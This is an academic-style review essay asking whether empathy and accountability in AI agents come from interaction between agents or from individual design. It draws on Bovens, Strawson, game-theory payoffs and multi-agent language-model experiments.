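# Whether empathy and accountability in AI systems come from interaction or from individual design

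## The claim, the rival account and the terms they use

An AI agent is a program that observes, decides and acts over several steps. Most recent agents run on a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Others run on a simpler learned policy, a rule that picks an action for each situation. Developers increasingly place many agents in one setting, where they trade, negotiate, split up work and send each other messages. Some of their behaviour looks social in a human sense, as when one agent helps another that is short of resources, punishes one that cheats or apologises for a mistake.

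Researchers disagree about where qualities such as empathy and accountability in AI systems come from. One claim, in its strong form, is that they arise from interaction between machines, so nobody could find them by examining one machine alone. The rival account is that they come from individual design, meaning everything an agent brings to an encounter: its architecture, its trained weights (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts) and its standing instructions. On a mixed account, design and situation produce them together.

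### Who holds which account

Few authors hold the strong form. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) come nearest to it in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They describe intelligence as relational and argue that large populations of agents will need lasting institutions with defined roles, as human societies do. In their example, a courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined slots, whoever fills them. This is close to saying that accountability lies between agents. They make no such claim about empathy, though, and their position still leaves room for design, since people would have to build the institutions. Evans et al. also call for government AI systems with values such as due process explicitly built in. Part of their evidence concerns single models, which began to produce something like an internal debate when training rewarded them only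 for accurate answers.

Other writers on the interaction side make weaker claims. Iyad Rahwan, a computational social scientist, described machine behaviour that is "not completely derivable from its design" in Quanta Magazine's *The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence*. Tsvetkova, in *Intelligent Machines Are Social Actors*, points out that even simple bots in a common environment can work against each other without anyone intending it. Dautenhahn (1997), in *Ants don't have friends*, reported a consensus that the word "agent" only makes sense where there are at least two agents. These claims are about behaviour in general or the meaning of a word, so extending them to empathy and accountability needs separate evidence.

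The clearest support for the rival account comes from an experiment. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, trained simulated agents that each had to keep an internal state in balance. In some versions, an agent could observe its partner's state. In others, the partner's state directly affected its own, which is called homeostatic coupling. Agents helped their partners only with this coupling, which is part of each agent's design. Lim and Yalçin (2026), in *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, describe a longer tradition of giving robots and virtual characters internal models of emotion. One proposal is an "artificial insula", named after a brain region that some neuroscientists think turns bodily states into feelings. It would register a robot's low battery or overheated motor as bad. But the robot that Lim built with a colleague using this approach also learned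 from human caregivers who praised, scolded and comforted it, so its empathy did not come from design alone. On accountability, an essay from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues from a definition, without experimental evidence, that being guided by others' moral claims requires understanding their capacity to suffer, which algorithms lack.

Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) give the fullest statement of the mixed account in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*. They borrow from an old debate in psychology over whether a person's traits or situation explains their conduct, treating a model's training as the "person" and its interactions with other agents as the "situation". Cranefield and Oren (2026) treat accountability similarly in *Designing for Accountable Agents*. They define it as a relation, then ask what abilities an individual agent would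 need to take part in one. For instance, the agent must decide how to act when it may later have to explain itself, and what information to keep for that purpose.

### Empathy, accountability and the terms around them

Psychologists commonly distinguish two forms of empathy. Cognitive empathy is working out what another is feeling or needs. Affective empathy is a change in one's own state caused by another's state, which Lim and Yalçin describe as automatic and unconscious mirroring. A skilled fraudster has plenty of cognitive empathy but may have no affective empathy. The difference matters for machines because the simulated agents above that could only observe a partner's distress did not help. Suh, Le and colleagues (2025), in *SENSE-7*, add that psychologists increasingly recognise another component, the motivation to help. Their own scale measures whether the human user of a chatbot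 perceives empathic behaviour, regardless of any inner resonance in the machine. That is a sensible way to assess a product, but it requires a human user, so it cannot simply be applied to two machines.

Definitions of accountability vary more. Cranefield and Oren cite a review of 217 articles, all on non-governmental organisations, that found 113 distinct conceptions of it. These share the idea that one party must answer for its conduct to another, who can judge it and impose consequences. Following earlier work by Schillemans, Cranefield and Oren divide the process into phases. First, the accountable party gives information about what it did. The other party then questions it, and it may defend itself. Finally, the questioner reaches a judgement and decides whether to impose a sanction, which is a penalty that others place on an agent for what it did.

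Suppose an agent that books laboratory equipment overruns its slot and delays another agent's work. If it sends a message admitting the overrun, it has completed the information phase. The full accountability relation exists only if the delayed agent, or someone acting for it, can ask why, reject the excuse and do something about the overrun, such as withdrawing the first agent's right to book. Without that last power, the exchange is only a report or perhaps an apology. The process can end in a sanction, but it may also end in compensation or in a change of procedure that prevents a repeat.

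A norm is a pattern of conduct that members of a group follow and enforce on one another. In older multi-agent systems, as *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes them, designers wrote norms in machine-readable form. Special "guardian" agents might then watch the others and fine or exclude offenders, or the agents might enforce the norms among themselves. Norms among language-model agents are usually looser and exist in the wording of their exchanges, which makes them hard to identify. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) warns against inferring a norm only from the fact that agents have come to behave alike, because different social processes can leave a population in similar states. It proposes asking each agent privately, in every round, what it expects others to do and what it expects them to approve of.

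Finally, emergence is a pattern in a group that nobody separately built or told any member to produce. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) set a stricter condition for an agent society. It must be a large population that interacts over time and whose collective behaviour does not reduce to that of its members, so two or three agents haggling over a price would not qualify. That threshold is too high for empathy, which needs only two parties. Their treatment of trading algorithms is more useful here. These programs interact at enormous scale, but each follows a fixed strategy, so Lee and colleagues attribute the collective patterns to the choices of the people who wrote the strategies. A surprising group result therefore does not by itself show that interaction produced it.

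### The prisoner's dilemma

Much of the experimental work uses a two-player game. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives a standard set of payoffs, with player A's points first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A scores higher by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So two players who care only about their own points both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

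There are several ways out, and they come from quite different sources. One is to change what a player values. Suppose A counts each of B's points as worth *w* of its own. Against a cooperator, A now gets 3 + 3*w* by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so cooperation is better once *w* exceeds 2/3. Against a defector, A gets 5*w* by cooperating and 1 + *w* by defecting, so cooperation is better once *w* exceeds 1/4. A player with *w* above 2/3 will therefore always cooperate. The weight *w* is a crude numerical model of concern for the other player, and it is part of A's design.

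Repeating the game can also lead to cooperation. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *p* of another, and that each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. Steady cooperation earns an average total of 3/(1 − *p*). Defecting at once earns 5 now and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation does at least as well whenever *p* is 1/2 or more, even for a player with no concern for the other. The threat of retaliation sustains cooperation, although each player still brings the rule of retaliating to the game. Sanctions can have the same effect. If other agents fine every defection more than 2 points, cooperation becomes the better choice whatever the other player does.

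The record of moves would look identical in all these cases, so cooperation in such a game is weak evidence of empathy unless the experimenter knows what produced it. The table also leaves out what the players believe about each other. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment in which people played repeated rounds against a person or a bot and were told, truthfully or falsely, which it was. Bots drew more cooperation than people did, but disclosing that they were bots removed this advantage.

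### How agents learn, and what "architecture" covers

An agent that learns by reward begins by acting more or less at random. It receives a number, the reward, for how well it did, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make the actions that led to high reward more likely. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn this way at once, so each one's partners keep changing their behaviour. A language model first learns, in pre-training, to predict the next fragment of text across a huge collection of writing. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good responses, and usually train it next on human judgements of which outputs are better. After that the weights normally stay fixed, but the model still adapts while it runs, because its instructions and the conversation so far affect each new output. This adaptation is called in-context learning, and it does not change the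 weights.

Ferrarotti and colleagues emphasize the contrast between reward-trained agents, which start with no prior knowledge and have to acquire social skills in training, and language models, which start every interaction with extensive knowledge of how people behave. The distinction is not absolute, since they also cite work in which language models improved their reasoning by playing competitive games against themselves.

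The word "architecture" therefore needs a broader meaning for language models than for the homeostatic agents. For the agents, it can keep its narrow engineering sense, because the experimenters added or removed one specific connection. Most language models share the same basic layout, the transformer. Two models with nearly the same layout may still treat a partner very differently because their developers chose different examples, rewarded different answers or wrote different instructions. Layout alone can't explain those differences, so a fair version of the rival account also covers training and standing instructions.

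Some influences are hard to classify as either interaction or individual design. Human feedback during training is a kind of social contact, but it happens before the agents meet and shapes each one separately, so it counts here as design. Platform rules fit neither category well. *Governance by Design* (2026), for example, specifies sixteen social institutions that an internet-wide agent society should develop. Someone would have to design these institutions, but they would not be part of any agent. When a group behaves well under such rules, the cause may be the setting rather than the agents' design or their spontaneous interactions.

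### Three meanings of "emerge from interaction"

The phrase can mean that an agent learned a quality by interacting with others and now stores it in its weights. In Yoshida and Man's example, agents displayed outward signs of their internal states, and a partner could learn to read the signs. It did this by running backwards, from display to state, the function that generated its own signs, which works as long as the two agents are built alike. An agent with this skill should keep it when it moves to a new partner of the same build. Both sides of the dispute can claim this case, because an individual agent holds a skill that it learned through interaction.

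A second meaning is that the quality appears at run time, among agents whose weights do not change. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simulation in which language-model agents formed norms purely through dialogue, without retraining. They also formed metanorms, which are norms about enforcing norms, such as disapproval of those who let a cheat go unpunished. But the experimenters had controlled how vengeful and how bold each agent was, and norms depend heavily on a readiness to punish. Ferrarotti and colleagues also note that such behaviour may disappear once an agent leaves the context in which it arose, unless some record of that context goes with the agent.

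On the remaining reading, the quality is a relation, so no agent can have it alone. Take two copies of a purchasing agent with the same weights and the same instructions. One works in a firm where an auditor can demand an explanation for any purchase and cut off its budget. Nobody has such power over the other. Only the agent with the auditor is accountable, and inspecting the weights would not reveal the difference. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) similarly treats personhood as a bundle of obligations that a community assigns, and Yasseri and colleagues report that science and technology studies regard accountability as a property of evolving social systems. If that is right, the strong claim is true of accountability by definition, but it no longer predicts anything about how machines will behave when someone calls them to account. It also does not follow that machines can stand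 in the relation. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) presents commitments and entitlements as irreducibly social achievements and still concludes that accountability cannot pass to machines.

The relational reading is much more contentious for empathy. Suh and colleagues report that some scholars of human–AI conversation favour it. Among philosophers, De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher (2010) defend a general version in *Can social interaction constitute social cognition?*, arguing that interaction can be part of social understanding as well as a context or an enabling condition for it. In *On the role of social interaction in social cognition*, Herschbach criticises this way of dividing interaction's roles.

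## Whether empathy or accountability can belong to one agent alone

On most definitions, accountability needs two parties, one who gives an account and one who asks for it. It is less clear that empathy does, because a person can feel for somebody who never finds out. So the claim that both come from interaction could be right about accountability but wrong about empathy.

### Accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum

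In 2007, when critics were complaining of "accountability deficits" in the European Union, Bovens asked in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* how to tell whether an official or agency was accountable. He proposed a narrow definition with the same steps that Cranefield and Oren describe, from explanation to possible consequences. In his terms, the actor is the party obliged to explain itself, and the forum is whoever the actor answers to, such as a minister, a court, an audit office or a journalist.

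Under this definition, a public body that publishes all its records is transparent, but it is not accountable until a particular forum examines them. Consulting the public before a decision is not accountability either, because accountability concerns past conduct. The consequences only have to be possible, and Bovens treats that possibility as the difference between being held to account and volunteering information. He avoids the word "sanction" because an ombudsman often has no power to punish but can still obtain redress. Someone other than the forum may also impose the consequences. For example, an audit office that finds waste usually cannot enforce its recommendations, but parliament can put pressure on the minister.

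An AI agent that keeps a full log of its actions is transparent, but it is accountable only if somebody reads the log and can act on it. An agent that finds a fault in another agent's work could serve as an accountability forum, as an audit office does, without having the power to punish, provided it can report the fault to a person or program able to withdraw the other agent's permissions.

Bovens chose to define accountability narrowly. He acknowledged a broader use, common in American debate, in which "accountable" is praise for a willingness to act openly and fairly. An individual could have that trait with nobody watching. He set this use aside because people disagree about its standards and nobody can measure its components on one scale. So accountability can belong to one agent alone only on the broad definition. An agent that volunteers its mistakes because its training rewarded candour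 is accountable in that sense, whether or not anyone can call it to account.

In *Freedom and Resentment*, P. F. Strawson (1962) drew a relational picture of responsibility from everyday moral life, where people care a great deal about the attitudes behind what others do to them. If someone treads on my hand, it may hurt just as much whether they did it by accident or out of contempt, but only the contempt provokes a certain kind of resentment. Strawson called resentment, gratitude and similar responses "reactive attitudes", and held that they reflect a demand for some degree of goodwill from the people we deal with. This could be taken to mean that being responsible is nothing more than being someone whom others treat in this way.

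### What a relation requires of its members

That conclusion does not follow, because the need for two members in a relation does not settle what each must be able to do to enter it. A contract needs two parties, for example, but courts will not normally hold a small child to one.

Strawson's own account allows for such requirements. He distinguished two kinds of plea that soften resentment, which later writers call excuses and exemptions. Someone who offers an excuse, such as "He didn't know" or "He was pushed", suggests only that this injury did not show a lack of goodwill. Others may still demand goodwill from the person excused. Someone who offers an exemption, such as "He's only a child", invites others to stop resenting the person altogether and to think instead about how to manage, treat or train them.

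The agent that overran its slot on the laboratory equipment can illustrate the difference. If the calendar had given it the wrong finishing time, it has an excuse, because it did not know its slot had ended. If the "agent" is instead a simple timer that switches the equipment on and off and has no information about other users, complaining to it would be pointless, and the sensible response is to reset it. The two cases differ in what each program can represent and do. No number of encounters with other agents would make it reasonable to blame the timer, unless the encounters also changed how it worked.

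De Mesel (2022), in *Taking the Straight Path*, draws attention to a neglected 1995 reply in which Strawson explained what makes an agent responsible. The philosopher Rajendra Prasad had found a flaw in one of Strawson's 1962 arguments, which was meant to show that blame would survive even if determinism were true and every event had a cause. Strawson conceded the point and answered that a responsible agent is one that could have acted otherwise. By this he meant that no overwhelming compulsion was at work, and that the agent had the resources and the opportunity to act differently. Ideally, the agent also knew what it was doing, was aware of other possibilities, and chose in the light of its beliefs, attitudes and preferences.

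Nothing on this list mentions a second party. De Mesel reconciles the list with the earlier account by separating the question of why people have a concept of responsibility from the question of how they decide whether it applies to a particular agent. People have the concept because they care about the goodwill of others, and the reactive attitudes belong to this first question. To decide whether the concept applies to an agent, they look to conditions like those on the list. If that reading is right, people ask for an account because of their relations with others, but whether it makes sense to ask a particular agent depends on that agent's abilities.

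Strawson saw no conflict between his conditions and the thesis that every event has a cause, so a program is not exempt merely because its weights and inputs cause its output. It is much harder to say whether a language model knows what it is doing in the sense Strawson needed, and he offered no test for this.

The forum, the party that asks the questions, also needs certain abilities. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Olsen, who says accountability involves establishing facts, assigning causes, applying standards to the reasons given, and building the capacity to sanction. The forum does most of this work, so two agents that accept every excuse do not hold each other accountable, however many messages they exchange.

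Accountability also can't be reduced to a set of abilities, since the two identical purchasing agents have the same abilities but only one has an auditor. It is a relation that requires both suitable parties and an arrangement that connects them.

### Empathy inside the individual and in the encounter

Empathy needs an object, but the object need not respond or even exist, as when a reader feels for a character in a novel. Accountability, by contrast, requires a forum, meaning a person or body to whom the agent answers, and the forum must be able to act.

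The psychologist Stephanie Preston and the primatologist Frans de Waal influentially described empathy as a mechanism inside the individual in *Empathy: Its ultimate and proximate bases* (2002). In their model, attending to another's state automatically activates the observer's own representations of that state, which then prompts bodily responses, such as a change in heart rate, unless something inhibits them. Preston and de Waal drew on older animal experiments, including one from 1964 in which rhesus monkeys had learned to pull a chain for food. When the experimenters made the chain also give another monkey an electric shock, most of the monkeys avoided it, and one pulled nothing for twelve days.

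Past dealings with others still matter in this model, because the observer's representations come partly from experience, and Preston and de Waal expected stronger empathy towards those who are familiar or similar. But an episode of empathy requires only the observer and some view of the other, so an agent with the right mechanism should respond to a stranger at their first meeting, and perhaps even to a recording.

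The American philosopher George Herbert Mead started from interaction between individuals in his lectures, published after his death as *Mind, Self, and Society* (1934). Two dogs circling before a fight adjust to each other's movements without meaning anything by their own. Mead thought a gesture acquires meaning when the individual making it can call up in themselves the response it calls up in the other. Someone who asks another person to fetch a chair is already starting to do so themselves, and may fetch it if the other person is slow. Children acquire a self in this way, by taking on other people's attitudes towards them. Sympathy is a special case, in which someone helping another person takes on that person's attitude.

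Mead thought a self could not arise in complete solitude, but he allowed that someone who already had one could keep it there. His theory is therefore about where the capacity comes from, while Preston and de Waal describe a mechanism that is already operating. The two theories conflict less than they first seem to, and both could be true of the same creature.

In *Participatory Sense-Making* (2007), Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo go further than Mead, arguing that an interaction can acquire a momentum of its own and affect how the participants understand each other. For example, two people who meet in a narrow corridor may both step to the same side, then both to the other. Each is trying to end the encounter, but their combined movements prolong it.

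Supporters of this view often cite an experiment that Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart published in 2009. Two blindfolded people each moved a cursor along a shared virtual line and felt a touch on a finger whenever the cursor met something. It could meet the partner, a motionless object, or a decoy that copied the partner's movements exactly but could not sense anything. They were asked to click when they met the partner. About two thirds of the clicks fell on the partner and fewer than a quarter on the decoy. Yet on any single contact, people were no more likely to click for the partner than for the decoy. The partner received more clicks because both people kept turning back to search for each other, so they met more often.

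This is good evidence that social perception can come partly from an interaction. It is much weaker evidence about empathy, because someone can detect that another person is there without registering what state they are in. Each participant also brought the habit of turning back after a contact, without which the pair would have drifted apart.

The theory also has a demanding condition for the individuals. De Jaegher and Di Paolo count an exchange as social interaction only if the participants are autonomous and remain so, and in their tradition the model of an autonomous system is a living organism that maintains its own existence. Current software agents might not qualify, so anyone who uses the theory to support a claim about machines has to explain how machines meet this condition.

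Affective empathy, at least, seems to require some mechanism in the individual agent, because by definition something in the agent has to change. Interaction may have built that mechanism and may supply much of what it responds to. Cognitive empathy can depend more on interaction. A partner who answers questions and corrects wrong guesses helps the agent understand them, so an agent might understand that partner well but still be poor at reading anyone who stays silent.

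### Agency as an attribution, and the risk to blame

Timaite and Castelle (2025) take a more radical view in *Agents Without Agency*. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is something one party attributes to another in a social setting, and that AI researchers are wrong to treat it as a quantity a model can have more or less of. On this view, the same chatbot can be an agent to one user and a tool to another.

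Timaite and Castelle adapted a scheme from Enfield and Kockelman that consists of flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, composing it for a purpose and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers being open to praise and blame, having a right to act and having a duty to act. Timaite and Castelle applied the scheme to six definitions of an agent from the mid-1990s and found no element of accountability in five. The exception was Cristiano Castelfranchi's definition, in which agents could expect one another to return a favour.

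Their practical worry is that describing AI systems as agents shifts blame away from developers. A firm that persuades the public that its product acts on its own may find it easier to blame the product for damage. They use the term "agency washing" for the way companies could avoid liability for their products' actions if the law made AI agents persons. Some evidence suggests that the public is not easily misled. Timaite and Castelle cite experimental research in which people became more likely to look for a human to hold accountable when a robot's action caused harm.

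The warning applies to the claim that accountability emerges among machines. If a group of AI purchasing agents reprimands one of its members for a ruinous order, the firm that runs them still has to answer to whoever lost the money. Saying that "the agents held each other accountable" could obscure this. For Bovens, the actor can be an organisation as well as a person. A firm can answer to a court while its software answers to an internal auditor, and neither relation replaces the other.

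The attribution view has a weakness. If agency were purely a matter of attribution, nobody could attribute it wrongly, and the complaint about agency washing would lose its force. Timaite and Castelle also appeal to facts about the machines. They suggest that blaming a current model for a failure would seem strange because the model does not keep learning and so would not change. They add that a model will readily explain what it did, but that the explanation may have little to do with how it produced the output. Both are limits of individual design that a developer might reduce. For example, an agent with fixed weights could still change its conduct if it kept a record of past reprimands and consulted it.

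### The case that machines can have neither

Some sceptics think that no arrangement of machines could amount to empathy, because machines are not alive. In *Processed Empathy*, a 2026 position paper on companion chatbots, O'Driscoll and Dechant begin with autopoiesis, the continual effort of a living system to keep itself in existence. They argue that living things care what happens because they can be injured and die, and that they resonate with others because they share that fragility. An AI system runs on hardware that is indifferent to its own survival, so on this view its kind words are only calculated predictions. They borrow a comparison from Bekkers and Ciaunica, who note that a computer can calculate the humidity and pressure of a rainstorm perfectly without getting wet.

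The objection is narrower than it seems. O'Driscoll and Dechant accept that a system can infer what a user intends and respond sensibly without feeling the user's pain, which concedes a good part of cognitive empathy. They also have in mind the care that a patient needs from a therapist, which is more demanding than one program responding to another's shortage of resources. The rainstorm comparison works only if empathy is like wetness, which a simulated storm does not produce, rather than like a calculation, which a simulation actually performs. The two sides disagree about which of these empathy resembles.

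Empathy may well have evolved because animals are mortal, but that doesn't mean it requires mortality. People also feel for a friend who has embarrassed himself at dinner, where nobody's life is in danger. Perhaps empathy requires having states that can go well or badly, and mortality is only one source of these. Engineers have already built simulated agents with something to lose in this sense. A sceptic can answer that a number falling to zero in a simulation is not a death, and that nothing about the number shows that the agent minds. Behavioural experiments cannot refute this objection because it is about experience.

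Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, object to tests of this kind. They argue that a standard requiring verified inner states will exclude every current and near-future AI system by design, because nobody can verify them. They would instead assess the relationships that people form with such systems. Their subject is whether people owe machines moral consideration, so the argument only partly applies here. It supports studying empathy in machines without first proving that they feel, but gives no reason to think that they do, because a state that nobody can verify may still be absent.

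*Asymmetric Communication* treats accountability as a position in a practice where people give and ask for reasons. Whoever holds this position can be challenged and sanctioned, and bears the consequences when others withdraw an entitlement. According to the paper, only humans hold this position, and making a model more capable would not change that because the position is not an ability. This objection to machine accountability does not depend on whether machines have bodies. By the same reasoning, the paper concludes that conventions arising among interacting models are stable patterns that count as norms only if people take them up at some stage of oversight.

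This argument seriously challenges anyone who infers accountability from behaviour alone, but it is less convincing as proof that machines can never be accountable. The paper describes the asymmetry as more than a feature of current technology, yet leaves open whether machines in future institutions could hold the position. An institution could also arrange the paper's conditions, at least outwardly, for something like the booking agent. It remains disputed whether an agent that lost its right to book would bear a loss or merely carry on with fewer permissions.

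In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) gives a simpler reason for keeping responsibility with people: machines run only when a person starts them. He is responding to what Matthias (2004) called the responsibility gap, where nobody controls a machine's actions well enough to take responsibility for them. He imagines a car factory whose robots find a part missing and alter the design instead of stopping. In his view the robots decided nothing, because their program provided for such adaptation from the beginning. But he admits that attributing the whole outcome to the person who pressed the button may go too far.

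An agent that needs someone else to start its work may still be accountable for it. A civil servant who acts only on instructions has to answer for how she carries them out, and the minister who gave them is accountable too. Calderonio argues more convincingly that an organism can choose whether to respond to an input, whereas a machine cannot object to being switched on. Language models do decline some requests, but only once they are running.

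Timaite and Castelle doubt that the law will soon recognise AI agents as persons, but they see no reason why an agent without that status could not be subject to some form of social accountability. They cite California, which has granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars to operate within limits. But companies hold those permits, so the example is clearer evidence that a firm can be held accountable for a machine than that the machine itself can be.

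### What an observer could check

Researchers can test for a good deal without deciding whether machines feel anything. For empathy, an observer would look for these signs in how one agent responds to another:

- The agent correctly identifies what the other needs, even when its own situation is different.
- A change in the other's condition alters an internal state that also guides how the agent looks after itself.
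- The agent helps more when the need is greater, although helping brings it no reward and refusing brings no penalty.
- The helping declines if an experimenter cuts the link between the other's condition and the agent's own state.

An agent that only identifies needs has only cognitive empathy. Writing "I'm so sorry" does not by itself show that a chatbot has empathy.

For accountability, the observer has to examine the agent together with its setting:

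- A particular person, agent or body can demand an account of the agent's conduct, and the agent is not free to withhold it.
- The account agrees with an independent record of what the agent did.
- The questioner can reject the account, and a consequence can follow, whether or not one follows in the case at hand.
- The agent acts differently when it expects to answer for its conduct, or changes its conduct after an adverse judgement.

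Bovens's definition doesn't require an agent's conduct to change, so an official who never improves can still be accountable under it. The requirement belongs on a list for machines because an arrangement that doesn't affect the agent is hard to tell apart from record-keeping. If a program's owner can restart it from a copy, whether a penalty can affect it depends on how people have built and deployed it.

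None of these signs would establish that an agent feels anything. An internal state that tracks another's distress and leads to helping serves some of the functions that sympathy serves in people, but it could do so without any experience. It is less clear whether accountability requires feeling. Bovens writes at one point that the actor must "feel obliged" to come forward, but his formal list says only that the actor has an obligation. Strawson connected having a moral sense with being open to attitudes towards oneself, such as guilt. An agent could report honestly, accept a penalty and behave better afterwards without feeling obliged or guilty. Someone who thinks real accountability requires guilt would call such an agent merely well regulated, and meeting these criteria would not prove that person wrong.

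## The comparisons that separate interaction from individual design

After finding signs of empathy or accountability, researchers still have to work out where they came from. A group may be helpful because its agents would have helped anyone, or because they became helpful after dealing with each other. Researchers can separate these possibilities by changing one thing at a time, in the order below. Most of the experiments illustrating these steps study other social behaviour, such as favouring one's own group, but the same comparisons would work for empathy and accountability.

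### 1. Take a solo baseline

A solo baseline is an agent's behaviour on the same decision when no other agent is present. To test helping, an experimenter might describe a second agent that has run out of resources, let the agent being tested send it some, and record the choice. The second agent is fictional and never replies. Helping should appear in this baseline if it comes from individual design, and should be missing or much weaker if it comes from interaction.

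*Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) reports that 4.2% of a language-model agent's messages showed any of the behavioural traits under study when it worked alone, compared with 64.3% in a group. The paper concludes that the traits emerge from interaction. However, the traits included agreeing with others, taking the lead and making small talk, which an agent cannot do alone, so part of the gap was inevitable. A fair comparison would measure a decision that the agent could make either way, both alone and in a group.

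A high baseline can also hide the effect of interaction. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) divided eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names. In each of ten rounds, every agent split ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. The agents then made single decisions, with or without the record of those rounds. Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave its own group minus the points it gave the other.

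When the agents lost nothing by giving, the group label alone added 6.2 points of favouritism in one model, GPT-4.1-mini, and the shared history added only 0.4. When the agents could keep points for themselves, the label added 1.8 points and the history 3.8. The first condition alone would suggest that past interaction had little effect on favouritism.

Comparing one agent with one group has a further weakness, because a result from two agents may not hold for twenty. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found that interaction in a simple coordination game could strengthen a model's existing biases, override them or introduce new ones. The outcome did not change in proportion to group size, and the pattern varied between models.

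### 2. Keep the weights fixed and change the company

The experimenter next places copies of the same model, with the same instructions, among different partners, or keeps the partners the same and changes what the agents remember or which messages reach them. Differences in the weights cannot explain any resulting change in behaviour. Under a strong interaction account, the change should be large, while under a strong design account, the agent should behave much the same with any partners.

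In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) put copies of one model into groups of eight and gave each copy a private briefing on how to divide a budget. Some groups then held 30 rounds of paired conversations about the budget, while others held none. Before and after, every agent answered an unrelated ten-item personality questionnaire. In one scenario, the answers of agents that had talked moved by a total of 1.68 points across five traits. The silent agents' answers moved by 0.76, because the model chooses its words partly at random. A second scenario produced almost the same difference.

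Zheng and colleagues attribute this difference to interaction, but one of their controls makes that doubtful. In it, each agent generated text as many times as the talking agents did, but alone. These agents' answers still moved by 1.45 points, about three quarters of the apparent effect of interaction. The remaining gap between them and the talking agents was not statistically significant in either scenario. Each of these conditions had only five to eight groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest social effect, but agents that have written nothing are still a poor comparison for agents that have talked for 30 rounds.

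Live partners are also hard to control because they behave differently in every run. For this reason, *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), a study of conformity, used only one active model at a time and scripted the answers of its supposed peers. The paper argues that little is lost, since a language model receives other agents' contributions only as text in its prompt. But a script can show only how an agent reacts to others, not what would happen if they also reacted to it. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of social simulations that use language models, classifies a prompt such as "10 others chose A" as pseudo-interaction.

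Chen tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, with both methods and got very different results. In live games with copies of itself, the model split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, which looks like a built-in preference for fairness. But when Chen gave it a scripted history in which each group had favoured its own members, it gave its own group 5.6 points more than the other. Every copy in the live games had opened with an even split, so even splits were the only behaviour the copies saw. The live result depended on both the model's opening move and its tendency to follow what others did.

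### 3. Keep the setting fixed and swap the model

Different models placed in the same surroundings should produce different outcomes if individual design matters most, but they should end up behaving alike if interaction matters most.

Chen tested fifteen OpenAI models and three from Anthropic. When giving was costly, shared history added 8 points of favouritism on GPT-5.6 Luna but only 0.7 on GPT-4o-mini. The scripted histories gave a cleaner comparison because every model received the same kind of script. After reading that each group had favoured itself, most models favoured their own group too, but Claude Opus 5.5 gave its own group only 0.8 points more. After reading that its own group had favoured the other group, it gave the other group 3.2 points more. Chen suggests that a model can have a built-in reluctance to favour its own group.

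When a live group is made up of copies of one model, changing the model also changes each copy's partners. To avoid this, the experimenter can replace only one member or script all the others. An apparent difference between two models may also come only from how they handle a particular phrasing. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose reduced the effect of history on GPT-4.1-mini from 3.8 points to about zero.

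Similar results from different models are also ambiguous, because either the setting or similar training may have produced them. Ferrarotti and colleagues discuss the objection that shared training data and similar fine-tuning push models towards the same behaviour. They reply that even agents with identical training can produce different collective outcomes when their starting conditions or patterns of contact differ. This is a good reason to vary the setting as well as the model.

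### 4. Remove a component

A lesion test removes one component of an agent to see whether a behaviour disappears. The homeostatic agents, for example, helped only when the coupling was in place. If the helping stops while the partners are still present, their presence alone was not enough to produce it. If the helping continues, the removed component was not necessary.

A single connection of this kind is harder to find in a large language model, so researchers more often remove an instruction or a memory. They should first remove any instruction that asks for the behaviour under study. *The PIMMUR Principles* covers 576 studies from 350 papers and reports that 50.6% of the prompts imposed constraints that predetermined the outcome. For example, one study of how false news spreads told its agents to "demonstrate confirmation bias". The audit also repeated five experiments under stricter conditions,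 and the reported collective effects often vanished or reversed. Those conditions covered the agents' memory and diversity as well as their instructions, so the changed results can't all be attributed to prompting.

Even an apparently neutral sentence can change how agents behave. The costless version of Chen's task included a statement that agents would receive nothing either way. Among agents with no history, removing that statement cut the share of all-or-nothing splits from more than half to a quarter.

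Removing a component can impair more than the behavior being studied. An agent that loses its memory may stop helping because it has forgotten the task, so the experimenter should check that it can still do unrelated work. Deleting the memory also changes the agent's design and erases its record of past encounters at the same time, so the experimenter can't tell which change affected its behavior. A better test keeps the memory in place and replaces its contents with an equally long record of something else.

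A component that receives signals from other agents will also look essential, even if the behaviour depends just as much on the signals. For instance, those agents cannot help a partner without the homeostatic connection, but the connection has nothing to transmit when there is no partner.

### 5. Return the agent to isolation

Finally, the experimenter takes the agent out of the group and repeats the solo baseline. A behaviour that depends on the group being present should fade, while one the agent has stored should persist.

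A solo baseline taken before the group forms is most informative for agents whose weights changed while they were in the group. If such an agent still helps when it is alone, the baseline shows whether it helped from the start or learned to in the group.

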